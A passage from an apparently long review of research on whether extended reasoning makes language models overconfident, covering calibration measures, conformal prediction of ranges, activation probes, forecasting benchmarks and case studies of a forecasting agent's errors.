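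Overconfidence in this experiment means overestimating how sure the scientists were. The model gave no estimate of how likely its own guess was to be correct, so it could have guessed "very high" with only 40% confidence in that guess. The experiment therefore shows that more reasoning can make a model misjudge the strength of scientific evidence, which is a serious fault, but unlike the other studies, it doesn't measure calibration.

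Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models for 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. For each statistic, the models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its level of reasoning.

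Across all the reasoning models, the ranges got wider relative to the estimates at higher levels of reasoning, but how often they contained the truth did not change significantly. The comparison is imperfect because some models answered different questions at different levels. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at the lowest level, where it often ran out of tokens, but gave usable answers to all of them at the highest.

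The wording of the questions may also have made the ranges too narrow. One prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in statistics often means the sampling error of a survey. A survey of many thousands of people has a small sampling error, even if the model's estimate of the result is very uncertain. Some models may have given the sampling error instead of the uncertainty in their own estimates.

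### Does looking things up help more?

Lacombe and colleagues argue that access to information matters more than the amount of reasoning. When they let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy on the climate labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, far higher than it reached with any reasoning budget.

But public reports print the hidden labels next to the statements, so a search could find both, and the model would only have to copy the label. The gain shows that search helps greatly when the answer is online. It's weaker evidence that search makes a model better at judging how strong the evidence is.

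Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that don't appear in published sources in the form asked for, and search made the models' estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2 improved, but not significantly. The test was small, with 25 questions from each of four data sets, and it used the lowest level of reasoning. It still suggests that much of the gain on the climate labels came from finding the answer itself.

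### Asking for flaws and other answers

Mei and colleagues also had models reason about their own earlier reasoning. After a model answered a question, a fresh session received the reasoning trace and stated its confidence in the answer. The researchers compared three prompts for this second session. With the first, the model only had to state its confidence based on the trace. With the second, it also had to identify flaws in the reasoning. The third and strictest prompt kept the instruction to identify flaws but left out the confidence stated earlier.

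In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The correct year was 1969, but the model guessed 1961 from the artists' biographies, with 75% confidence. When told to look for flaws, it noted that the reasoning relied on guesses about dates and lowered its confidence to 20%.

On average, the two prompts that asked for flaws reduced ECE, while the neutral prompt increased it slightly. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% when it was asked for flaws, while Claude's rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts.

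Asking a model to find flaws might lower its confidence in every answer. This would reduce ECE on hard questions, where the models are too confident, even if the review found no real mistakes. On StrategyQA, an easier test, the strictest prompt made calibration slightly worse, which hints at this effect. Reporting AUROC before and after the review would have helped show whether the review only lowered confidence overall.

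Another prompt asked for the five best guesses, with a probability for each, before the final answer. This is closer to scenario-based reasoning because it makes the model write down alternatives. With this prompt, o3-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini had a lower ECE than with the other prompts and about the same accuracy. Claude's accuracy and calibration both got worse, so listing alternatives evidently doesn't help every model.

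### Questions with several right answers

Listing alternatives matters most when a complete answer has many parts. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, built a test called MuSoBench. Its problems require finding either every timetable that fits a set of courses, rooms and teachers, or every group of numbers that adds up to a target.

In one of the examples, the numbers are 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48, the target is 62, and there are five solutions. A model that gives only 22 + 40 and 14 + 48 has made no mistake, but its recall, the share of solutions it found, is just 40%. Guan and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100, and calculated ECE by comparing these ratings with recall.

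The experiment used three pairs of models, each with one model that reasons in short chains and one that reasons in long chains. On the timetables, every short-chain model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78%. The long-chain model had a lower ECE in all three pairs. It was below 10% for o4-mini but still above 56% for the open models.

Two of the three pairs consist of different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, so the length of the reasoning isn't the only difference. In a more informative test within single models, the researchers stopped long reasoning traces after successive rounds of reflection and asked for an answer each time. With more rounds, the models found more solutions and became less confident. Temperature had little effect, as one would expect if rewording a chain of thought doesn't make it cover more possibilities.

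The size of the errors is harder to interpret. Asked for its confidence in "the proposed answer", a model might rate whether the listed solutions are correct, in which case 100% could be justified in the example above. It might instead rate the chance that the list is complete. ECE here compares confidence with recall, the share of solutions found, which doesn't exactly match either interpretation. The claim that short chains are overconfident therefore depends partly on how the model interpreted the question, but the finding that they miss most solutions does not.

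When the researchers told the models to recheck their answers, the second attempt added few solutions, at most about 3% of the total, even with long reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that short-chain models rarely corrected their errors, but in their own table these models removed 65% to 99% of their wrong timetables. DeepSeek-V3 removed 99% of its wrong timetables but also lost 93% of its right ones, which looks more like starting again than careful correction.

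Combining many attempts helped more. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B 32 times per problem with long reasoning and pooled all the different solutions. On the timetables, recall rose from 10% to 50%, but ECE fell only from 77% to 64%, so most of the calibration error remained.

### Questions on which people disagree

For some questions, a good answer reflects how much people disagree. A common language test asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and people often read the same pair of sentences differently. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used questions of this kind and some that ask which of two explanations is better, each judged by 100 people. If 60 people chose one option and 40 chose another, a model should ideally give those options probabilities of 60% and 40%.

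The researchers measured token probabilities for seven open reasoning models before and after a long reasoning trace. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and data set, the probabilities were closer after reasoning to the shares of people who chose each answer. This happened even in some cases where the model's top choice got worse. On one data set, a Qwen model agreed with the majority 69% of the time before reasoning and 64% after, but its probabilities still moved closer to the human shares. So reasoning doesn't make token probabilities worse on every task, even though Welch and colleagues found that it inflated them on questions with one answer.

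Chen and colleagues then gave each model the traces that the other models had written. On one data set, the choice of trace accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in how far the model's probabilities were from the human shares, while the model reading the trace accounted for 83.3%. The researchers conclude that a reasoning trace determines the top choice but has little effect on how the model divides the remaining probability.

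The accuracy result fits the idea that a model takes its answer from the end of the trace. When the researchers used only the first 80% of each trace, the choice of trace accounted for 38% of the variation in accuracy. That share rose to 99.5% only when they used the full trace, which usually ends by stating a conclusion.

The 8.7% comes from comparing traces with one another, not from comparing reasoning with no reasoning. If every trace brought a model ten points closer to the human shares, the choice of trace would explain none of the variation, but reasoning would still have helped a great deal. Although traces could still affect the distribution, the experiment shows that it hardly matters whose trace a model reads.

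Human disagreement also differs from the probability of an event. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked about likelihood directly in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They took 105 situations from an existing test of common-sense reasoning and paired each with its two possible consequences separately, making 210 items. One item pairs "A drought occurred in the region" with "The crops perished". At least 25 people rated how likely each consequence was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each item 30 times.

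The models agreed fairly well with people about very likely and very unlikely consequences. People often gave ratings near the middle of the scale, but the models rarely did, though GPT-5 did so more than the others. The models' repeated ratings also varied much less than ratings from different people.

We can't strictly call this overconfidence, because nobody knows how often crops really perish in such a drought, and the people could be too cautious. But a second group of people gave very similar ratings (the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.98), so the difference from the models isn't just noise in the human answers.

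Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on a sample of 30 items and found no significant change in the median rating for any item or model, either towards the middle or away from it. They contrast this with the rise in overconfidence that Mei and colleagues reported. The two results are compatible, because Kamath and colleagues studied ratings of how likely an everyday event is, while Mei and colleagues studied confidence in an answer that may be wrong. Kamath and colleagues could also have missed small changes, since they had 30 ratings per item.

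The reasoning traces don't fit well with the idea that models are too certain because they follow a single line of events. The researchers read 100 traces and found alternatives explicitly considered in 90 of them. In one item, a bicycle has a flat tyre and the suggested consequence is that the owner pumps it up. Kimi K2's trace includes other possibilities: the owner might replace the tyre, take the bicycle to a shop or do nothing. Models that list such alternatives still tend to give ratings near the ends of the scale, so they evidently don't give the alternatives enough weight.

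### What explains the disagreement?

The content of the reasoning is the best-tested explanation. Yoon and colleagues removed one element at a time from traces that R1-Distill-Qwen had written for two sets of general-knowledge questions. They then had the model give its answer and confidence again, based on the edited trace.

| Trace | ECE, first set | ECE, second set | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
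|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking from the trace left ECE about as high as removing the whole trace, while accuracy hardly changed. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing single-path reasoning, and it supports the suspicion that such reasoning inflates stated confidence.

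However, GPT-4.1 kept only the parts of the traces that supported the final answer, so the edit removed any evidence against that answer along with the detours. Anyone who hears only one side of a case has some reason to be more confident. A trace that a model writes without detours from the start may be different, because there may have been no doubts to remove.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models could benefit by putting three examples of long, exploratory reasoning in the prompt. ECE fell for all three models on both sets of questions. For GLM-4, it fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on the first set. The prompt didn't change the models themselves, so at least part of the gain doesn't require special training. The examples also made the reasoning longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of style.

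Short prompted chains and long trained ones also differ in how calibration changes as the reasoning proceeds. When the researchers stopped the models at eleven points along the trace, calibration mostly improved steadily in the long-reasoning models. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and their Brier scores on the second set were best before they had written any reasoning. A study of short chains and a study of long ones could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

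The length of reasoning alone explains less. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to make models continue after they had finished, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. Podolak and Verma found that most of the improvement in AUROC came within the first few hundred tokens. Mei and colleagues began at a low level of reasoning rather than at none, so their starting point may already have included most of the benefit. This would reconcile the studies, but it's still a conjecture. Testing it would require the same models, questions and measures at levels ranging from no reasoning to a very large budget.

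It also wouldn't explain the results on climate and cancer, where the model's guesses were more overconfident with a few hundred tokens of reasoning than with none. A plausible reason is that the model was guessing an expert's label rather than judging its own answer. No one has tested this by having the model do both tasks on the same statements.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because studies can measure either calibration or discrimination. Podolak and Verma found a large gain in AUROC, which measures discrimination, but a model with that gain could still be far too confident. This difference in measures can't explain all of the conflict, because Yoon and colleagues found improvements in both.

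The answer also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Welch and colleagues found inflated confidence only in token probabilities. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models become more confident in the option they select if they reason first, even when that option is wrong. The paper suggests that this is related to the way models predict each token from the previous ones, but leaves open whether that is the full cause.

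The proposed causes inside the models have much less support. Mei and colleagues suggest that on hard questions, longer reasoning makes the probabilities collapse onto the most likely path, but they couldn't measure this without access to the token probabilities. Guan and colleagues propose "cognitive rigidity", in which a model settles too early on a few lines of thought. As evidence, they show that attention in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B is spread more widely during long reasoning. A longer text also gives the model more tokens to attend to, which could produce the same difference.

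Training may also explain the overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that developers reward models for sounding confident because the people who rate answers prefer confident and coherent ones, but they didn't test this. The idea is worth testing because models responded so differently to the same instructions. Extra reasoning raised o3-mini's confidence in wrong answers by 7 points and Claude's by only 2, while searching for flaws helped o3-mini and made Claude worse. A general account of how reasoning affects confidence would have to explain these differences.

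## Does reasoning make forecasts of future events overconfident?

The experiments so far used questions that already had answers, and those answers may have been in the model's training data. If so, high confidence is justified, but it comes from memory rather than from weighing evidence. This can't happen when a model forecasts in April whether a product will launch by 30 June, because the outcome isn't known yet.

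### Waiting for the outcome, or going back in time

The most direct test is to ask models about future events and wait for the outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as the market's probability of that event. Many models had small calibration errors on the 1,367 events. But the researchers gave every model the current market prices, so a model could have been well calibrated just by staying close to them.

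Waiting for events to be decided takes weeks or months, so many researchers use backtests instead. They choose a past date, ask about events that have since been decided, and give the model only documents from before that date. Later information can still leak in through the search tool or through training. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a backtest of 1,417 questions from October 2025 for *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026). The answers from Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to draw on information that nobody could have had in October. Because of such leaks, *AI forecasting in 2026* treats backtests as inconclusive evidence that any system forecasts as well as superforecasters, who are among the most accurate human forecasters.

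### KalshiBench and the meaning of "confidence"

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi that all closed after the models' training data ended. Nel reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a setting in which GPT-5.2 reasons at great length. The other three models had ECEs just under 0.3. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

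The paper's tables undermine that conclusion. The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no", and then to give its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions, even though it answered "no" on 231 of them. It evidently gave its confidence in its own answer instead.

Nel's calculation treated the confidence numbers as probabilities of "yes". The paper gives an accuracy of 33.7% for GPT-5.2's forecasts above 90%, but that is the share of the events that happened. Another table gives the number of wrong answers at that confidence level, which implies that GPT-5.2 was right about 72% of the time. Its average confidence there was about 96%, so it was overconfident by about 24 points, not the 62 that Nel reports.

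Three of the other models also mixed up the two meanings. Qwen3, for example, gave a number of 50 or more on 180 questions but answered "yes" on only 72. Claude mostly followed the instruction. The table below uses Nel's figures for confidence in whichever answer was more likely according to the number, which avoids most of the problem.

| Model | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | ECE as reported |
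|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 points | 0.297 |

All five models still look overconfident, though with 300 questions a gap as small as Claude's could be chance. The three that Nel describes as reasoning models have the largest gaps. But they come from different developers and differ in much more than their reasoning, and Nel prompted all five models to reason before answering. Nel didn't test any model both with and without reasoning, so KalshiBench can't show that reasoning caused the overconfidence.

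### One forecaster with and without its reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues made that comparison within a single model. They studied the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Eternis-Forecaster, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The questions have short written answers, such as the name of the court where a rapper's first hearing will take place. Most prompts include five news articles and a statement that the model will be judged by a Brier score.

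The smaller version was overconfident, as its answers at 93% confidence showed earlier. To test whether this depended on the sampling temperature, Sarfati and colleagues asked it 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Average confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, the share of runs that agreed on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's stated confidence didn't reflect this growing inconsistency.

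The researchers then forced the larger version to answer with its reasoning left empty, and compared the results with runs in which it reasoned freely. They ran each condition ten times per question, on a main test set and two sets of Al Jazeera questions that differed from the training data.

Average confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning. On the main set, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, so the questions came in almost the same order of confidence. The correlation was lower on the Al Jazeera sets, at 0.87 and 0.78. A high rank correlation doesn't rule out a general rise in confidence, because adding ten points to every forecast leaves the order unchanged, but Sarfati and colleagues also found no systematic shift up or down.

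Reasoning changed the answers more than it changed the confidence. The forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main questions, and on 64% and 56% in the other two sets. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the main set and by less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time, kept it 72% of the time, and presumably replaced it with another wrong answer the other 24% of the time.

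The 72% looks like lock-in, but could also come from missing information. When the forced answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the model's list of likely candidates. In the smaller version, accuracy was 86% to 94% when an article in the prompt mentioned the right answer and 26% to 33% when none did. If the articles don't name the court and the model has never learned it, more reasoning can't supply the name. Many of these questions were therefore uncertain because the model lacked facts, rather than because the future was undecided.

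If the model's stated confidence doesn't change and its accuracy rises by 1.9 points, reasoning makes it very slightly less overconfident. That contradicts the simple claim that reasoning inflates a forecaster's stated probabilities, at least on average for this model. But the comparison used averages over ten runs, and single runs can be overconfident even when their average isn't, as in the launch example, where some runs gave 95% and others 20%.

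Combining these results also assumes that the two versions of the model behave alike, because the researchers measured overconfidence mainly in the smaller version and tested forced answering on the larger one. The developers had also trained Eternis-Forecaster specifically to forecast, which may have taught it to judge a question's difficulty from the prompt alone. If so, other models could depend more on their reasoning. In Podolak and Verma's experiment with a general model, stated confidence was almost useless without reasoning.

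### Sharper answers with the same stated confidence

Reasoning did change the token probabilities, though not the other measure of confidence. Sarfati and colleagues found that on 67% of questions, the probability of the leading answer was higher after the model's own reasoning than before it. The share of matching answers was also 67%, but this is a coincidence.

Suppose the question is in which month a product will launch. Before reasoning, the model gives "June" a probability of 0.5, "July" 0.3 and "August" 0.2. It then writes a trace that ends "so June is the most likely month". The token probability of "June" might rise to 0.95, because the model now only has to repeat the trace's conclusion. If the model then states its confidence in June, the trace doesn't require that number to be higher than 0.5, because June can be the most likely month at that probability.

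Welch and colleagues found the same kind of rise in token probabilities on questions about images. Reasoning appears to have made the forecaster much more confident if we measure confidence by token probabilities, but its stated probabilities barely changed.

The model's uncertainty before reasoning predicted its accuracy afterward. Sarfati and colleagues divided 302 questions into three equal groups by how widely the model's token probabilities were spread over different answers before it reasoned. Accuracy after reasoning was 56% in the group with the least spread, 39% in the middle group and 13% in the group with the most. They describe reasoning as helpful only in the middle group, but their figures show a four-point gain both there and in the group with the most spread. When the model answered immediately on questions with little spread, it used 30% to 47% fewer tokens with no measurable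 loss of accuracy.

A reasoning trace also doesn't always show what changed a forecast. The researchers removed news articles from the smaller model's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases, this changed the forecast by more than five points, but in 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Rewriting a trace to sound less certain might therefore not change the forecast.

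### Reading confidence from inside the model

If a model's stated confidence is too high, its internal activity might provide a better estimate. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's activations whether each answer would prove right. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probes learned from past forecasts with known outcomes, and the language model itself didn't change.

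Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted whether the model would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76, about as high as its stated confidence reached after reasoning. As with forced answering, this shows that most of the information the model had about whether it would be right was available before it began to reason.

After a probe cut the smaller model's ECE by about half, the researchers repeated the experiment with two general models from the GLM family. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes. The probes also separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did, but this advantage remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air after the researchers removed runs in which the trace gave away the answer or the probability.

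Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", which goes further than the evidence from Eternis-Forecaster. Its stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did, so the probe did better only on the scale of its numbers. The probe had been fitted to thousands of known outcomes, and the stated confidence had not been fitted to them in the same way. The type of probe also mattered, since one type read the same activations and separated right from wrong answers well but was persistently overconfident.

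On mathematics problems, the researchers made the comparison fairer by also adjusting the model's stated confidence to known results. For a model already trained for calibration, the adjusted confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). Probes can supply better-calibrated confidence, but this doesn't prove that the model already had a calibrated estimate that it didn't report.

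### When the forecast is a range

Many forecasts are about amounts, such as how many units a firm will sell. A model can give a range to indicate its uncertainty about an amount, and researchers can check how often such ranges contain the true value. Hobor and colleagues found that models' 95% ranges for population statistics were much too narrow, and they also tested a way to correct the ranges.

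More reasoning didn't consistently improve the estimates themselves. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at the lowest reasoning level to 39% at the middle one, and barely changed after that. Claude Opus 4.5's median error stayed at about 23% throughout. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do better with less reasoning, but at the lowest level it left a fifth of the questions unanswered, and the ones it answered were probably easier.

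The correction is called conformal prediction. Hobor and colleagues applied it separately to each model, reasoning level and data set, in four steps:

1. Set aside 30% of the answers, for which the true values are known.
2. For each of these, divide the error by the width of the range: score = |true value − estimate| / (upper end − lower end).
3. Find a score, q, that is at least as large as about 95% of the scores, with a small adjustment for the number of answers.
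4. Give every other question a new range: estimate ± q × (upper end − lower end).

Suppose a model estimates that 40% of adults have some condition, with a range of 38% to 42%, and the true figure is 50%. The error is 10 points and the range is 4 points wide, so the score is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. If q is also 2.5, another estimate of 20% with a range of 17% to 23%, which is 6 points wide, becomes 20% ± 15 points, because 2.5 × 6 = 15. The new range, 5% to 35%, is five times as wide as the old one.

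After this correction, the ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time for most combinations. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, got a similar result on rough estimation problems. Ranges that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so 65% of the time, and a conformal adjustment raised this to 99%.

With this method, a single terrible estimate can make every range very wide. Each data set had 100 questions, so Hobor and colleagues had at most 30 answers to learn from in each case. With 30 answers and a target of 95%, their formula uses the largest of the 30 scores. The method also stretches all ranges in a group by the same factor, so it adds no knowledge about individual questions.

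The correction's guarantee depends on new questions being similar to those used to fit it. That assumption is reasonable when researchers draw both sets of questions at random from the same list of statistics. But a firm that corrected its forecasts using launches from calm years couldn't rely on the guarantee during a shipping crisis.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about news from September 2025 to January 2026. The models could search articles from earlier in 2025, and their ranges were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. None reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

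More reasoning helped here in most cases. These are the shares of ranges that contained the true value at each level of reasoning:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

A model can raise this share by giving wider ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalises both width and misses. This score improved from low to high reasoning for the two Claude models and Gemini, and barely changed for GPT-5.1. The three models' gains therefore didn't come only from wider ranges. All four models remained overconfident, but reasoning made three of them less so, the opposite of what Nel concluded.

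Some of these questions were about things that had already been decided. One was about how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. They agreed on 300 billion dollars in November 2024, before the models' training ended, so a model could have remembered the figure. Such questions make the ranges look more reliable than they would be for events that are still undecided.

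### Problems with a known true probability

Checking probabilities against outcomes requires many forecasts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by inventing problems with known true probabilities.

Each problem gives the model a list of past cases and asks about a new one. For product launches, the list might record whether each firm had booked advertising, had its factory ready and had approval, and whether it launched on time. In the simplest version of the researchers' rule, only the number of "yes" entries for these features matters. If 35 of the 50 firms with two "yes" entries launched on time, the chance for another firm with two is 70%. The problems had zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features.

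The researchers asked for a probability and, separately, for decisions that depended on it. Suppose a shop should order stock only if the chance of a launch is above 70%, and the true chance is 65%. A model that estimates 75% and places the order has lost something through a wrong belief. A model that correctly estimates 65% and still places the order has failed to act on a correct belief. The total loss is the sum of the two parts:

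total loss = loss from a wrong belief + loss from not acting on the belief

Several leading models made no serious errors on problems with zero or one feature when they reasoned. These included GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five. Most of the loss came from wrong beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made large errors on even the simplest problems, mainly because its decisions didn't match its stated probabilities. Even when the researchers told it the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

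Reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at this kind of problem, where correct steps in the trace are evidence about the answer, as they are in maths. But a launch forecast doesn't usually come with a list of 50 similar launches.

The measure is also a limited test of overconfidence. It counts a wrong probability only if it leads to a worse decision, so a model that said 69% instead of 65% would lose nothing in the shop example. It also doesn't show whether the wrong beliefs were too extreme or too cautious. And because the prompt didn't state the rule, some of the errors may have been reasonable guesses at a different rule. The losses fell when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by a rule based on which features were present.

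### Forecasts that stop short of the reasoning

Models sometimes make a good forecast and then retreat to a more conservative one, so writing an argument does not always make a model surer of its conclusion. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, by the forecasting-systems company FutureSearch, describes such cases. They come from the backtest by Liptay and colleagues at the company. Expert human forecasters examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, which could search and read documents before answering. They found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the forecasts, and this kind of retreat was one type of error.

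One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many voters. That gives 1.34 million, above the threshold, but the agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles". It gave the event a 25% chance, and more than 2 million people voted.

Another question was whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year without a US veto. The agent said the United States could sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan, and cited an earlier resolution of that kind, but gave the event only an 8% chance. On 17 November, the Council adopted a US-sponsored resolution endorsing the plan, with thirteen votes for and none against.

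In a third case, the agent gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact, although it had noted that escalation could push them to talk. President Trump called the Venezuelan president on 21 November.

FutureSearch calls this underconfidence because the agent didn't trust its own reasoning. By the definition used here, though, an 8% chance of a resolution is 92% confidence that there won't be one. The agent was too hesitant about its argument for change and, if 8% was too low, overconfident that there would be no resolution.

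The peso forecast was overconfident in both senses. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%. The rationale had seven paragraphs with sources on why the peso would fall, and one bullet point on the possibility that the coming election would reverse the trend, which is what happened. This resembles the single-path reasoning in the launch example, except that the agent mentioned the alternative.

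Liptay and colleagues describe a similar case. In October 2025, a Nigerian union of university staff had announced an ultimatum, then a two-week warning strike, then an indefinite strike. The agent gave a 72% chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least a week. It relied heavily on the union president's promise that there would be "no going back", although the president had also said that the union would meet again to decide on the next strike. Talks continued, the union suspended the warning strike, and no qualifying strike took place. A more accurate system that FutureSearch built had given 30%.

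These cases can't establish how common either error is, because the researchers chose them for their bad forecasts, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has some misses. The turnout estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so it didn't justify a high probability either. To reduce hindsight bias, the researchers took about half of the 130 cases from those where the agent did worst compared with the better system, which is sensible but still selects for failure.

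Calibration over the whole set is more informative. Liptay and colleagues report the part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration, which averages the squared gaps between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 7 percentage points for the Opus agent, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Grok 4.20. Grok had the smallest gap but was the least accurate of the four because it was the worst at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

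The better system had a typical gap of about 4 points, and its rationales more often emphasized how the forecast could turn out wrong. When another model ranked ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were in each rationale, this habit was among the top three in 38% of the better system's rationales and under 10% of the Opus agent's. This doesn't show that the habit caused the improvement, because the system also combined several forecasts and used a fixed format for its rationales.

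Errors can also enter before any of this reasoning, through false memories, and reasoning built on a false memory could still look careful at every step. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models about past events and then about similar future ones. Forecasts were worse where a model had confidently misremembered the similar past events, while remembering nothing was less strongly linked to worse forecasts. The study could compare forecasts of still-undecided events only with market prices, and Bhaskara and colleagues note that gaps in the training data might explain both the recall errors and the forecast errors.

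### The strongest models in late 2026

Live results show that AI forecasts are rapidly becoming more accurate. Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast the same events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, general models without special software were close in accuracy to the combined forecast of the site's users, but still far behind its professional forecasters. Systems built for forecasting were about nine months ahead of the general models.

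By mid-November, such systems were competing with the best people in open tournaments. According to FutureSearch, which compiles the standings and also competes in them, its system scored above the third-placed human in the summer's Metaculus Cup, and another bot, laertes, led the whole field. In a tournament on financial markets, a human led and FutureSearch's system scored above the second-placed human. ForecastBench scores forecasts of undecided events on a scale where an uninformed forecaster gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. The top entry had 69.5 and FutureSearch's best had 67.6.

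These standings rank accuracy and don't report calibration. The most useful recent calibration figures come from a backtest. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, along with an archive of older news and a web search that screened out later pages. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.173 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.181, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Their calibration differed much more, with ECEs of 0.058 and 0.110. The ECE doesn't show whether either model was overconfident or underconfident.

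On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the leading models did about as well as the market when they could search for news, but every model did worse than the market without search. Search also improved calibration for seven of the eight models. The researchers didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so these results can't separate its effect from that of better information.

FutureSearch's newest backtest has 2,386 questions from April and May 2026. On its yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116 and GPT-6 Astra 0.137, though Claude ran at a very high reasoning level and GPT-6 Astra at a low one. Claude's training data run to May 2026, but several checks showed no sign that it had learned the outcomes. These scores aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' scores because the questions differ.

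Better models still make some of the same mistakes. On about a quarter of the questions in the backtest by Wang and colleagues, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. In one case, nearly all the published forecasts had overestimated how much a film would earn on its opening weekend. The models also found the few lower forecasts, but gave them little weight because they treated them as unlikely extremes.

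## How does scenario-based reasoning produce a probability?

In scenario-based reasoning, a model has to state its estimate of how likely each scenario is, including any it might otherwise dismiss, such as the film's weak opening weekend. It also estimates how likely the outcome is in each scenario, and calculates its forecast from these numbers.

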